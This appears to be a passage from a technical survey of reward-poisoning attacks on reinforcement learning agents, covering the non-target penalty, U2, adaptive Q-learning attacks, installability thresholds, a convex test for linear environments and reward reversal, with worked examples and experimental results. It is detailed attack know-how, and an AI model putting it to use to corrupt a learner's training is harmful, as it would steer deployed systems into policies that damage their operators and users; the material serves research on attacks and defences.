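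The survey reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that a finite coefficient C* is both necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed record in finite environments. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to C*. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data, though this is again a worst-case statement. An attacker who has seen both a and b can still steer the learner from 10 to 9, but cannot discover the −8 by analysing those episodes.

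This condition is fairly weak, because the data need to cover only one policy. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the algorithms that achieve such guarantees are pessimistic, meaning that they give a low estimate to anything the data cover poorly. With the rewards reversed, a pessimistic attacker assumes that unexplored actions earn the learner a lot, and so never proposes going to L. The attacker could instead gamble that unexplored actions earn the learner little. That would succeed if the trap gave −10, but if it gave 20, the attack would lead the learner to the best policy in the environment.

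In large environments, good coverage may not be enough. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) studied learners that approximate Q-values with a function, such as a neural network. They proved that these learners can learn efficiently from a fixed record only under restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about what the function can represent than supervised learning needs. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists several combinations of assumptions that work and several that fail. Data covering all policies, combined with a strong condition on the function class called Bellman completeness, works in every case it lists. But according to the tutorial, coverage of all policies is hard to achieve, since in a game such as Go almost every position can be reached by some policy.

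### What the attacker would have to know

Sun and colleagues limit their argument to attackers without prior knowledge. An attacker with the right knowledge can skip the search entirely.

An attacker who knows the environment's rewards and transitions can find the worst policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode. At L the lower reward is −10, from the trap, and at R it is 9, from b. At the start, left then gives 2 − 10 = −8 and right gives 0 + 9 = 9, so the worst policy goes left and chooses the trap. This is ordinary planning on −R and requires no episodes. Knowing only half of the model may not help much, as the bound of Domingues and colleagues shows for an attacker who knows only the rewards. Xiao and colleagues note that estimating rewards takes few samples compared with estimating transitions, so the transitions are the more valuable half to know.

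Instead of a written model, the attacker can use a simulator and run a learner in it with the rewards reversed. The attacker then chooses every action, so the limits on passive data no longer apply. If the simulator can start from any state and action, the number of samples required grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the planning horizon.

Sometimes the attacker already knows a bad policy, perhaps from common sense or from a past failure. For example, an attacker can guess without any data that a delivery robot earns little reward by driving in circles.

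The attacker may also have a dataset that covers bad behaviour, such as logs from early training, from a discarded version of the system, or from deliberate exploration. Xiao and colleagues mention reward-free exploration methods, which use a polynomial number of samples to collect data broad enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. That includes −R, so an engineer who publishes such a dataset to help others train good policies also makes it possible to find a near-worst policy.

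An attacker who knows only the learner must still find a bad policy. Xu and colleagues point out that computing the most damaging attack for a given budget is hard even in small, finite environments where the attacker knows both the environment and the learner. An attacker who knows exactly which policy to install still has to work out which rewards to change, by how much and when.

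## How is a learner steered once the target policy is known?

An attacker with a target policy can steer the learner by reducing the reward whenever the learner's action differs from the target policy's and leaving it unchanged otherwise. Xu and Singh proposed this attack in 2023 for deep learners, assuming that the attacker knows neither the learner's algorithm nor the environment's rewards and transitions. They call it the "adaptive target attack", but "non-target penalty" is a clearer name because the rule doesn't depend on what the learner has learned so far.

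### The non-target penalty

At each training step, the attacker does four things:

1. Observe the state s, the learner's action a and the genuine reward r.
2. Work out the target action, π†(s).
3. Measure the distance d(a, π†(s)) between the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Pass on the reward r − Δ·d(a, π†(s)).

With discrete actions, the learner loses nothing if its action matches the target policy's and the full Δ if it doesn't. With continuous actions, the loss is proportional to the distance between the two actions. If Δ is 50 and a robot's action is a quarter of the maximum distance from the target's, the robot loses 12.5. The attacker only needs a copy of the target policy and enough computing power to run it once per step.

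Take the two-step example with the same target as before (right-b, with safe at L) and Δ = 2.

| Path | True value | Non-target actions | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-safe | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-trap | −8 | 2 | −12 |
| Right-a | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Right-b | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Right-b now looks best, so an efficient learner will settle on it. The attacker didn't have to know that the trap reduces reward by 10, or even that there was a trap. But the attacker's penalty must be large enough. If a gave a reward of 12, right-a would still look best, with 10 left after the deduction.

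In general, the penalty lowers the value of each policy in proportion to its path-dependent distance from the target, D(π, π†):

V̂(π) = V(π) − Δ·D(π, π†).

The target itself loses nothing. It comes out ahead if, for every policy that behaves differently,

Δ > [V(π) − V(π†)] / D(π, π†).

In the example, the largest of these ratios is 1, for right-a, so any Δ above 1 works. If the attacker has a strict per-step limit, some targets may need more than it allows.

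Xu and Singh also prove that, among all rules that change a reward by at most Δ·d(a, π†(s)), the penalty gives the target policy the largest possible lead over its closest rival. Any such rule can lower a rival policy's value by at most Δ·D(π, π†), and the penalty lowers every rival's value by exactly that amount.

### Why spending falls as the learner complies

The cost of the attack follows from the efficient-learner assumption. If the target is optimal in the poisoned environment and the learner can cope with that environment, then on average over training runs

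average distance from the target actions ≤ δ + p

summed size of all reward changes ≤ (δ + p)·T·Δ.

Here T is the number of training steps and Δ is the largest penalty. By assumption, the learner's average distance exceeds δ only with probability p. Since that distance is never more than 1, the overall average is at most δ + p. The second bound follows because the attacker applies a penalty of at most Δ per unit of distance. For example, with 10,000 steps, Δ = 2, δ = 0.02 and p = 0.05, the learner departs from a discrete target on at most 7 per cent of steps on average, and the changes add up to at most 1,400 on average.

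The bound helps explain the attack's cost but is less useful for predicting it, because nobody knows δ and p for a deep learner in a newly poisoned environment. Xu and Singh argue that the penalty makes the target policy easier to learn, because every departure from it is penalised immediately and, with continuous actions, smaller departures are penalised less. The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), still relies on the efficient-learner assumption, so the attack is "universal" only as far as that assumption holds.

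In the two-step example, the attack cost falls as the learner adopts the target policy. A new learner that acts at random departs from the target on half its steps, so the attack cost averages 2 per episode. Once the learner prefers the target action in every state and takes the other action only 5 per cent of the time, the average drops to 0.2 and stays there as long as the learner keeps exploring at that rate.

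A smaller penalty can require more total change to the rewards. With Δ = 0.5, right-a still has the highest value, 9.5, so the learner settles on a and the attacker applies the penalty in almost every episode. With the same exploration, the average change is about 0.48 per episode, more than twice as much as with Δ = 2, and the attack still fails. In Xu and Singh's experiments, too, the total change did not rise steadily with Δ.

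The attacker could reward target actions as well as punish the others. Xu and Singh tested a "greedy" version that adds Δ to the reward for a target action and subtracts Δ for any other. When all episodes have the same length, this is equivalent to penalising non-target actions by 2Δ and adding a bonus of Δ at every step, and the bonus doesn't change how policies rank. The greedy attack thus doubles the target's advantage for a given per-step limit, but the attacker has to alter every reward. With the figures above, the changes would add up to 20,000 instead of at most 1,400.

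### How well the penalty worked on deep learners

Xu and Singh tested the penalty on several standard tasks. The table shows four of them, which are CartPole, Acrobot (where the learner swings up a two-part arm), and two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The learners on CartPole and Acrobot used variants of deep Q-learning. The robots were trained with DDPG and SAC, two algorithms for continuous actions. Each cell gives the average distance from the target actions over all of training, first without the attack and then with it.

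| Environment | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d (SAC) | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The learner took the target action on 91 to 98 per cent of steps in Acrobot and 76 to 89 per cent in CartPole. The figures for the robots are average distances between continuous actions, so they can't be converted into shares of steps. In all four environments, the learner came closest to the random target policy, which usually scores badly, so an attacker can do damage with it without searching for a target.

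Xu and Singh describe the budgets as very limited, which is true of Acrobot but questionable elsewhere. With the expert target, the attacker changed the rewards on CartPole and Walker2d by more per step, on average, than a good learner earns. The average change on CartPole was 1.2 per step, while every genuine reward is 1. On Walker2d it was 9 per step, while the expert policy earns 4,622 per episode, or about 4.6 per step if episodes run to the usual limit of 1,000 steps.

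Another set of experiments imposed a fixed total budget, and the attacker stopped when it ran out. The learners trained for 240,000 steps on MountainCar and 600,000 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and the attacker's per-step limits were 3 and 50. On MountainCar, with a total budget of 0.3 per training step, the greedy attack used up its budget after a tenth of training. The learner then received genuine rewards for the actions it had just learned to prefer and soon corrected itself. Under the penalty, the learner stayed close to the target policy for much longer. By the time the budget ran out, it rarely took other actions, so it gathered little evidence that they were better than they had seemed.

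Xu and Singh also compared the penalty with Sun and colleagues' attack on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, using a target policy that always chooses the same action. The two were about equally effective, but the penalty ran about 50 times faster and required no knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The comparison covered only this task, and the penalty was modified to obey Sun and colleagues' budget limits.

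The penalty's main disadvantage may be that it is slow, because the attacker has to wait for the learner to explore. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a fixed rule can need exponentially many steps in the number of states, while an adaptive attack needs only polynomially many.

### Planning the smallest change

An attacker who knows the environment can calculate which rewards to change and by how much. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, assume the attacker knows all the rewards and transitions but nothing about the learner's algorithm. They look for the smallest change that makes the target policy better than every other deterministic policy by a chosen margin, η. Their general attack can change transitions as well as rewards.

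Checking every rival policy would be impractical, since an environment with S states and A actions has A^S − 1 of them. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the "neighbours", policies that differ from the target in only one state. With nine states and two actions, there are 511 rivals but only nine neighbours.

If the attacker leaves the target actions alone, the smallest sufficient penalty has an exact formula. For a learner that maximises its average reward per step, the attacker subtracts from each non-target action

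Δ*(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s) + η/μ(s)]⁺.

Q(s, a) − V(s) is the learner's gain from taking a once in state s and then returning to the target policy, compared with following the target throughout. Both values come from the real environment and are measured relative to the target's average reward. μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour policy choosing a in s spends in that state. The superscript + replaces negative results with zero. A rarely visited state needs a larger penalty for the same margin, because its rewards contribute little to the average.

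The two-step example needs only one change. At R, a earns 1 more than b. Going left earns 6 less than going right, and the trap earns 11 less than safe, so neither needs a penalty. As before, lowering the reward for a by 1.5 puts right-b ahead by 0.5.

The formula assumes that every policy visits every state, which isn't quite true in the example. Since right-b never reaches L, no penalty can create a margin between choosing safe and choosing the trap at L, though the difference doesn't matter to the attacker.

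Rakhsha and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Write G for the largest gain from any single departure from the target, or zero if no departure gains anything. When the attacker changes only rewards and wants to keep the largest change small, that change lies between

(α/2)·G and G + η(1 + D).

D is the longest expected time that the target policy takes to get from one state to another. α measures how much the possible next states overlap across all states and actions. It is 0 if there is no overlap in the worst case and 1 if the overlap is complete. In the four-state chain in Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, a move fails 10 per cent of the time and sends the learner to a random state. This makes α = 0.1, so the upper bound is at least 20 times the lower one.

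The attack that makes the smallest change against a learner that plans from a complete poisoned model can require large total changes against one that learns online. In the two-step example, an attacker could lower a by 0.75 and raise b by 0.75, which keeps the margin at 0.5 and halves the largest change. Online, however, the attacker would then have to make a change of 0.75 whenever the learner reached R, even when it obeyed. With 5 per cent exploration in each state, these changes total about 0.71 per episode on average, ten times as much as when subtracting 1.5 from a alone.

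For online learners, Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require the attacker to leave the target actions unchanged. If the learner maximises its average reward, the expected share of non-target steps is then at most

[μ_max/(ηT)] × [expected regret + 2·max|V̂|],

where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and V̂ is the target's relative value in the poisoned environment. Multiplying by the largest change gives a bound on the average tampering per step. If regret grows with the square root of T, training for a hundred times as long cuts both bounds to roughly a tenth. A wider margin requires larger penalties but guarantees fewer departures.

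The simulations used the chain and a nine-state navigation task, each with two actions per state. The attacker could alter both rewards and transitions, and each result is an average of 20 runs. The learners were UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, and Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. Both learned to follow the target policy in both environments. The share of non-target actions and the average cost kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning. When the attacker could also poison the target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to time.

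### Learning the environment through other learners

Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 attack, U2, starts without this knowledge. It applies to learners that train one after another in the same environment, such as personal assistants adapting to similar users. The attacker uses the early learners to study the environment and then attacks the rest.

During the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability, so all actions are equally good. If the learner hardly tried one of them, it could not distinguish this environment from one where that action was slightly better or one where it was slightly worse, and it would choose badly in at least one of these. A learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies therefore has to try every action in every state. Meanwhile, the attacker records the genuine rewards and transitions, including those for bad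 actions, which the learner would normally avoid.

The attacker uses these records to build a set of environments that very probably includes the real one. It then chooses a penalty large enough for all of them:

Δ̂(s, a) = [Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + η/μ_low(s)]⁺.

This penalty comes from the earlier formula, using the highest plausible value for the alternative action and the lowest plausible values for the target and for the time spent in the state. As data accumulate, the estimates tighten and the penalty shrinks. The attacker stops exploring once it can guarantee that no penalty exceeds the ideal one by more than a chosen amount, m. An attacker that already has suitable records can skip the exploration phase.

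Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost per step is at most

(k₀/L)·c + (max Δ* + λ + m)·N/T.

The first term is the cost of exploration, which uses at most k₀ learners at a cost of up to c per step. The second is the cost of the attack itself, where each learner takes at most N suboptimal steps in T steps and λ is the penalty for each departure from the target. k₀ grows only logarithmically with L. For example, if exploration took 50 of 10,000 learners, the first term would be 0.005c.

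The guarantee requires many learners and an environment in which every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. This excludes combination locks and other environments where a wrong move puts important states out of reach. The number of observations that the proof requires for each state and action contains the factor 1/[(1 − γ)⁴m²], which is ten billion when γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1. A real attack might need far fewer observations, since the proof only shows how many are sufficient.

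### What the targeted attacker gains from knowledge

U2's exploration phase serves a different purpose from the search stage of a reward-minimising attack, though the two look similar. The attacker knows the target policy π† before exploration begins, so the data cannot change the target and can only show that a smaller penalty would be enough.

In the two-step example, suppose an attacker knows only that every reward lies between −10 and 10. The totals of any two paths differ by at most 40, so a penalty of 41 is guaranteed to teach the learner right-b. The table compares this attacker with better-informed ones, for a learner that has settled on the target but still takes the other action 5 per cent of the time in each state.

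| What the attacker knows | Change to the rewards | Average tampering per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward is between −10 and 10 | −41 for every non-target action | 4.1 |
| Enough to guess that 2 is sufficient | −2 for every non-target action | 0.20 |
| The whole environment | −1.5 for a | 0.07 |

All three attackers install right-b, but the best-informed one uses less than a fiftieth of the budget that the worst-informed one uses, and its changes are much harder to notice. Under a tight budget, this difference could determine whether the attack succeeds. A reward minimiser also needs the same data to decide whether to target right-b or left-trap. Without that data, a larger budget only helps it steer the learner towards what may be the wrong policy.

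### Adjusting the attack during training

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack with no separate exploration phase. The attacker starts without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities and updates the attack after each batch of experience. The attacker can alter the recorded next state as well as the reward, but must know which states can follow each state and action.

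The attacker keeps a table of the Q-values it wants the learner to reach, in which each target action has a higher value than the alternatives by a fixed gap. It also keeps a false reward for every state and action, and a probability of replacing the real next state with a random reachable one. After each batch, it adjusts the false rewards to fit the desired Q-values. It then adjusts the desired Q-values to bring the false rewards closer to the real ones while maintaining the gap, and updates the replacement probabilities in a similar way.

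Li and colleagues tested the method on a Q-learner in a small maze. Each move gave a reward of −1, crossing an undesirable square −5, and reaching the destination +10. From the first square, the learner would normally go right, but the attacker wanted it to go down, through the undesirable squares. On average over five runs, the learner's Q-values settled close to the attacker's, and moving down had the highest Q-value, by the intended margin of 1.

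This test was easy in one important respect, because the environment supplied a sample for every state and action in every iteration, so neither the learner nor the attacker had to explore. The attack also raised the reward for moving down, so the attacker must keep altering rewards after the learner complies. Li and colleagues describe both U2 and the non-target penalty as heuristic, but U2 has a proven cost bound, while they leave the convergence of their own method to future work.

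In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues returned to estimating the environment first and then calculating an attack, one that leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. They prove their results for an attacker who knows the environment and give experimental evidence for one who has to estimate it.

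## Is every policy equally hard to install?

Sun and colleagues' comparison assumes that an attacker can lead a learner to one policy about as easily as to any other. The two-step example contradicts this for an attacker with a per-step limit. The table shows how large the non-target penalty must be for each path. If a path never reaches R, the target action at R is b.

| Target path | True value | Closest rival | Penalty must exceed |
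|---|---|---|---|
| Right-a | 10 | none, already the best | 0 |
| Right-b | 9 | Right-a | 1 |
| Left-safe | 3 | Right-b | 6 |
| Left-trap | −8 | Right-b | 17 |

Left-trap needs the largest penalty because right-b earns 17 more and has only one non-target action, going right. If the target action at R were a, the last two figures would be 7 and 18.

An attacker who can deduct at most 10 can't install the worst policy, left-trap, and does better by targeting left-safe. With left-trap as the target and Δ = 10, the poisoned values are −8 for left-trap, −7 for left-safe, −10 for right-a and −1 for right-b. The learner therefore settles on right-b and earns 9, while the attacker keeps deducting 10 in almost every episode. With left-safe as the target, the same limit is sufficient and the learner earns 3.

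The attacker can lower these thresholds by also penalising the target action in states that the target policy never visits. If it deducts Δ from both a and b at R, every path to the right loses 2Δ. The threshold then falls to 3.5 for left-safe and 11 for left-trap. The attacker rarely has to make the extra deductions, since a learner that follows the target policy rarely reaches R. However, the attacker has to know that the target policy never reaches R.

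Worse policies are sometimes harder to install, but not always. Suppose a service makes 100 recommendations per episode, each a choice between an item that earns 0.5 and one that earns 0.4, and no choice affects a later one. Always recommending the worse item loses 10 per episode, yet the attacker can install that policy with a penalty just above 0.1 each time the learner chooses the better item, because that choice gains the learner only 0.1. If a single action caused the whole loss of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 10. A limit on the penalty at each step therefore makes it easier to cause damage through many small mistakes than through one large one.

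### Thresholds for a Q-learner

Zhang and colleagues derived general thresholds for Q-learning in finite environments, for an attacker who knows the environment and can change each reward by at most Δ. Adding Δ to every reward indefinitely would raise each Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ), and no attack can move a Q-value further in the long run. At most, an attack can raise one action's value by this amount and lower another's by the same amount, so it cannot close a gap larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ) between them.

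Let Q* be the Q-values of the optimal policy under the real rewards. In each state, take the difference in Q* between the best action and the best action that the attacker would accept, and let Γ be the largest of these differences. Two thresholds follow:

- Below Δ₂ = (1 − γ)Γ/2, no attack can keep the learner on the target policy.
- Above Δ₃ = (1 + γ)Γ/2, the attacker can enforce the target policy in all but a finite number of steps.

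A further threshold, Δ₁, is the same for every target. It has the same formula as Δ₂, but with Γ replaced by the smallest difference between the best and second-best actions in any state. Below Δ₁ the learner still learns the optimal policy, so both kinds of attacker fail. These results assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

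Γ depends on the target's worst single choice, not on its total loss, which is why the service with 100 small mistakes is so easy to attack. Two targets in the same environment can have very different thresholds. If one target's Γ is ten times the other's, the attacker needs ten times the per-step limit to be sure of success.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a chain of five states in which each move costs 0.1 and reaching the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. With γ = 0.9, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal, at 0.0069, because no target is easier to install than this one, and Δ₃ is 0.132. At this discount factor, Δ₃ is always 19 times Δ₂, so the theory does not cover the wide range of limits between them. Attacks with Δ = 0.1 succeeded in the experiments, which shows that Δ₃ is higher than it needs to be.

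### What an adaptive attack gains

Zhang and colleagues proved the upper threshold with a fixed rule, which is as slow as the non-target penalty can be. Their "fast adaptive attack" instead guides the learner to the target states. The attacker begins with the target state farthest from the start and chooses false rewards that make the learner travel towards it. Once the learner prefers the target action in that state, the attacker moves on to the next farthest, while preserving the target actions it has already taught. At each step, it calculates the reward that will make the learner rank the desired action highest after its next update.

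The proven limit on the number of steps the attack needs contains the factor (A/ε)^k, where A is the number of actions, ε the learner's exploration rate and k the number of target states. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20. The attack is therefore guaranteed to be fast only when the target specifies actions in a few states, and the guarantee is much weaker for a bad policy that requires a long sequence of particular actions.

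On the five-state chain, the fixed rule with Δ = 0.2 left the learner's preferences off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 took about 30 steps, and a version that Zhang and colleagues refined with deep reinforcement learning took 13. This comparison favours the adaptive attacks, which had five times the per-step limit. But when every attack could use Δ = 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states, the steps needed by the best fixed rule the team found still grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while those needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. At Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks lost their advantage.

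### When rewards have a fixed range

Rangi and colleagues prove that some target policies are impossible to install if the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and the attacker leaves target actions alone. Their counterexample has two states and two-step episodes. In either state, the learner can stay or switch to the other state. Switching earns 1 on average from either state, while staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The target policy is to stay in both states.

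Starting from the first state, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A learner that switches and then stays earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to 0, because staying in the second state is a target action and the attacker may not alter its reward. The attacker could get around this by reporting a reward of 1 for staying in the first state, but would then have to keep altering rewards after the learner adopted the target policy.

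Always staying is also the policy with the lowest true value in this environment, so a reward minimiser can't install the worst policy either. It can instead make the learner stay at the first step and then, at the second step, switch if it is in the first state and stay if it is in the second state. If the attacker reports 0 for every other action, this policy earns 1.25 from the first state, against 0.6 for the best other policy, and 1.2 from the second state, against 1. An unattacked learner would earn 2 from either state, so the reward minimiser cuts the learner's reward by about 40 per cent in an environment where the targeted attack is impossible.

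Changing only actions doesn't work in the counterexample. When the learner tries to switch at the first step, the attacker can either allow it, which earns more than the target policy, or replace it with staying, which at best produces a tie. Changing both actions and rewards works for any suboptimal target. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The executed actions then always match the target policy, so a learner that departs from it gains no future benefit and loses the immediate reward.

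Against learners whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, this combined attack requires a total amount of manipulation of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such learner with a lower order of manipulation, because one existing robust algorithm withstands any attack that uses less.

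Even here, some policies take more manipulation to install than others. The bound on the manipulation needed is inversely proportional to the smallest average reward of any target action, because that is what the learner loses by departing from the target. A smallest reward of 0.01 gives a bound 50 times as high as a smallest reward of 0.5. A reward-minimising attacker tends to target the actions that earn least, which raises the bound. However, an attacker who can replace actions does the damage from the first episode, before the learner has adopted the target policy.

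If rewards have no fixed range, Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker can install any suboptimal target by changing rewards alone, again with total tampering of order √T. At the start, their attacker knows only a range for the average rewards. It estimates the rewards as training proceeds, and makes up for not knowing the transitions by reporting a reward so low that no future gain could compensate for it. The assumption that all policies are about equally hard to install is therefore most plausible when each change can be as large as the attacker likes, because the attacker can then install any target, although some still need more tampering than others.

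### A test for linear environments

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has d numerical features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. Linear rewards limit the attacker because actions share features, so lowering one action's reward may also lower another's.

Suppose a film service has a short, a medium and a long film, and the average share watched falls in a straight line with length, from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4. The learner also fits a straight line. No attack can make the medium film its single favourite, because the middle point of a straight line is never higher than both ends. An attacker can make the long film the favourite by leaving its 0.4 alone and reporting 0.2 for the short film and 0.3 for the medium one. A targeted attacker who wants the medium film therefore fails, but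 a reward minimiser can still install the long film, which is the worst of the three.

The general test is a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently. It searches for false reward functions that make the gap ε as large as possible, under three constraints:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's poisoned Q-value is at least ε higher than that of any other action.
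2. The rewards for the target actions in those states do not change.
3. The parameters of the false reward function for each step have a length of at most √d, the same limit as for the real ones.

The largest possible gap is ε*. If it is positive, the target is optimal under the false rewards by a clear margin, so the total cost of attacking a no-regret learner grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If ε* is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that no such low-cost attack can force LSVI-UCB, a standard no-regret learner, onto the target. If one could, the learner's estimates would satisfy the constraints with a gap of at least 0, but the largest possible gap is negative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also count ε* = 0 as robust, because the target then at best ties with another action. In the film example, ε* is 0 for the medium film. In Rangi and colleagues' counterexample,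 it is 0.5 minus 0.6, or −0.1.

"Robust" here describes one target policy in one environment, and it rules out only attacks in which the total tampering becomes negligible relative to the length of training. An attacker willing to tamper in every episode may still succeed.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the predictions on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making the HalfCheetah robot run backwards. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a neural network to produce a linear representation of each. Because the training is random, different runs on the same task produced some representations that the test classed as attackable and others as robust. They attacked 100 of each kind per task, for up to 20,000 episodes.

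| Task | Classed as attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Classed as robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The attacks also needed less poisoning over time in all the attackable cases, but not in 92 to 95 per cent of the robust ones. The test is therefore a good guide, although the learner still ended up with the target behaviour in about a tenth of the robust cases. Because the same task appears in both columns, the results concern the learned representation more than the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantees may not carry over to the original environment. They produced the attackable and robust cases partly by stopping training early, so differences in representation quality may also explain some of the contrast.

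A separate experiment on synthetic environments added noise to the estimated rewards. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, its sign stayed correct at least 98 per cent of the time. When ε* was closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98 per cent without noise to 60 per cent at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign. An attacker who has to estimate the environment may therefore misjudge which policies they can install, especially when ε* is close to zero.

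### Choosing among many acceptable policies

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their programme to sets of policies that all visit the same states, so an attacker who would accept any policy in such a set can test them all at once. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to solve a separate programme for each one.

Suppose an attacker has two candidate policies, only one of which is installable. An attack designed for the installable policy controls the learner along that policy's path. If the false rewards make the other policy's first action look better, the learner takes it and enters states that the attack wasn't designed for. The attacker can't enforce the other policy there, and the learner has already left the installable policy's path.

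This restriction matters for an attacker who would accept any bad policy, since bad policies can visit quite different states. In the two-step example, left-safe and left-trap visit the same states, so one programme could cover both, but right-b needs its own. An environment with 20 states and two actions has about a million deterministic policies. An attacker who only wants some damage can stop at the first bad policy with a positive ε*. An attacker who wants to find the most damaging installable policy, or to establish that no bad policy can be installed, may have to check a very large number of them. Finding the most damaging one also requires calculating each candidate's true value separately, because ε* measures how firmly the attacker can install a policy, not how much harm it does.

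*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* proves that this kind of choice can be hard even with complete knowledge of the environment. The designer looks for the smallest change to the reward table, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, that keeps the learner to the allowed actions. Finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method.

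Approximating the smallest cost is also hard. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest cost is at most a value ξ or more than ξ·√((SA)^(1−p)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and four actions, that factor approaches 20 as p approaches 0. The problem is hard because the number of permitted policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. When the target is a single fixed policy, an efficient algorithm can find an approximate solution with a proven guarantee.

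The problem is easy to solve when actions don't affect transitions, because the designer can treat each state separately. The easiest action to install in each state is then always the permitted one with the highest immediate reward. In other environments, the easiest policy to install may not be the best-performing one. In one of the paper's test environments, the goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the first. The best permitted policy heads for the goal worth 10, but the paper's search algorithm chose the goal worth 5 because it was easier to steer the learner there. On a measure of cost minus performance, where lower is better, the algorithm's choice scored 3.82 and the best permitted policy scored 14.96.

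The paper's general bounds allow such exceptions. The attack cost of installing a policy is at least (1 − γ)/2 times the policy's shortfall in performance from the optimum, so it can't be arbitrarily small for a very bad policy. The upper bound is also proportional to the shortfall, apart from a term for the required margin, but it multiplies the shortfall by 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. If γ = 0.9 and μ_min = 0.01, the two multipliers are 0.05 and 100, so a bad policy can easily have a lower attack cost than a better one.

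The hardness result leaves open how hard the problem is for reward minimisers. It concerns sets of policies defined by which actions are allowed, and the set of "every policy worth less than 5" usually can't be defined that way. It is also a worst-case result about finding the attack that needs the least budget. A reward minimiser with plenty of budget can pick one bad policy and treat it as a fixed target.

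### When only the reward minimiser succeeds

A targeted attack fails whenever the attacker can't install π†, even if it could install many other policies, whereas a reward minimiser fails only if it can't install any sufficiently harmful policy. For a Q-learner with a per-step limit between Δ₁ and the target's Δ₂, the targeted attack is impossible, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the learner may not settle on the optimal policy either. If a reward minimiser can make the learner prefer a worse action in a state the learner visits often, it still lowers the learner's reward.

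In the two-step example, under the non-target penalty, when the limit is between 6 and 17, an attacker who insists on left-trap fails, while one who wants any value below 5 can install left-safe. When the limit is between 1 and 6, an attacker who wants to sell product b can install right-b, but a reward minimiser can't bring the learner's value below 9.

The reward minimiser can use its wider choice only if it knows which harmful policies it can install within its budget. Γ depends on the Q-values of the real environment, and the convex programme requires that environment's rewards and transitions. Without this knowledge, an attacker with a limit of 10 may try to install left-trap and fail, leaving the learner earning 9. The attacker can see that the learner keeps going right and try another target, but every failed attempt uses up part of the budget.

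## Can the attacker skip the search for a bad policy?

An attacker who knows nothing about the environment can reverse the sign of every reward, so that the learner itself looks for the worst policy, or draw a target policy at random and hope that it is bad. Neither method requires the attacker to learn which policy is worst, which Sun and colleagues treat as a necessary first step.

### Reversing every reward

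In the two-step example, the attacker replaces each reward r with −r. It must see each reward before the learner does, but it doesn't need to know the rewards in advance. The learner then receives −2 for going left and 10 for the trap, so left-trap appears to be worth 8, more than any other path. An efficient learner settles on that path and actually earns −8.

Reversal also solves the attacker's shortage of data, because a learner that improves on reversed rewards takes bad actions more and more often. The learner now does the searching, so the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues applies to it, and it may need tens of thousands of episodes in the hardest environments. But the learner was going to explore anyway, so the attacker only has to tamper with the rewards.

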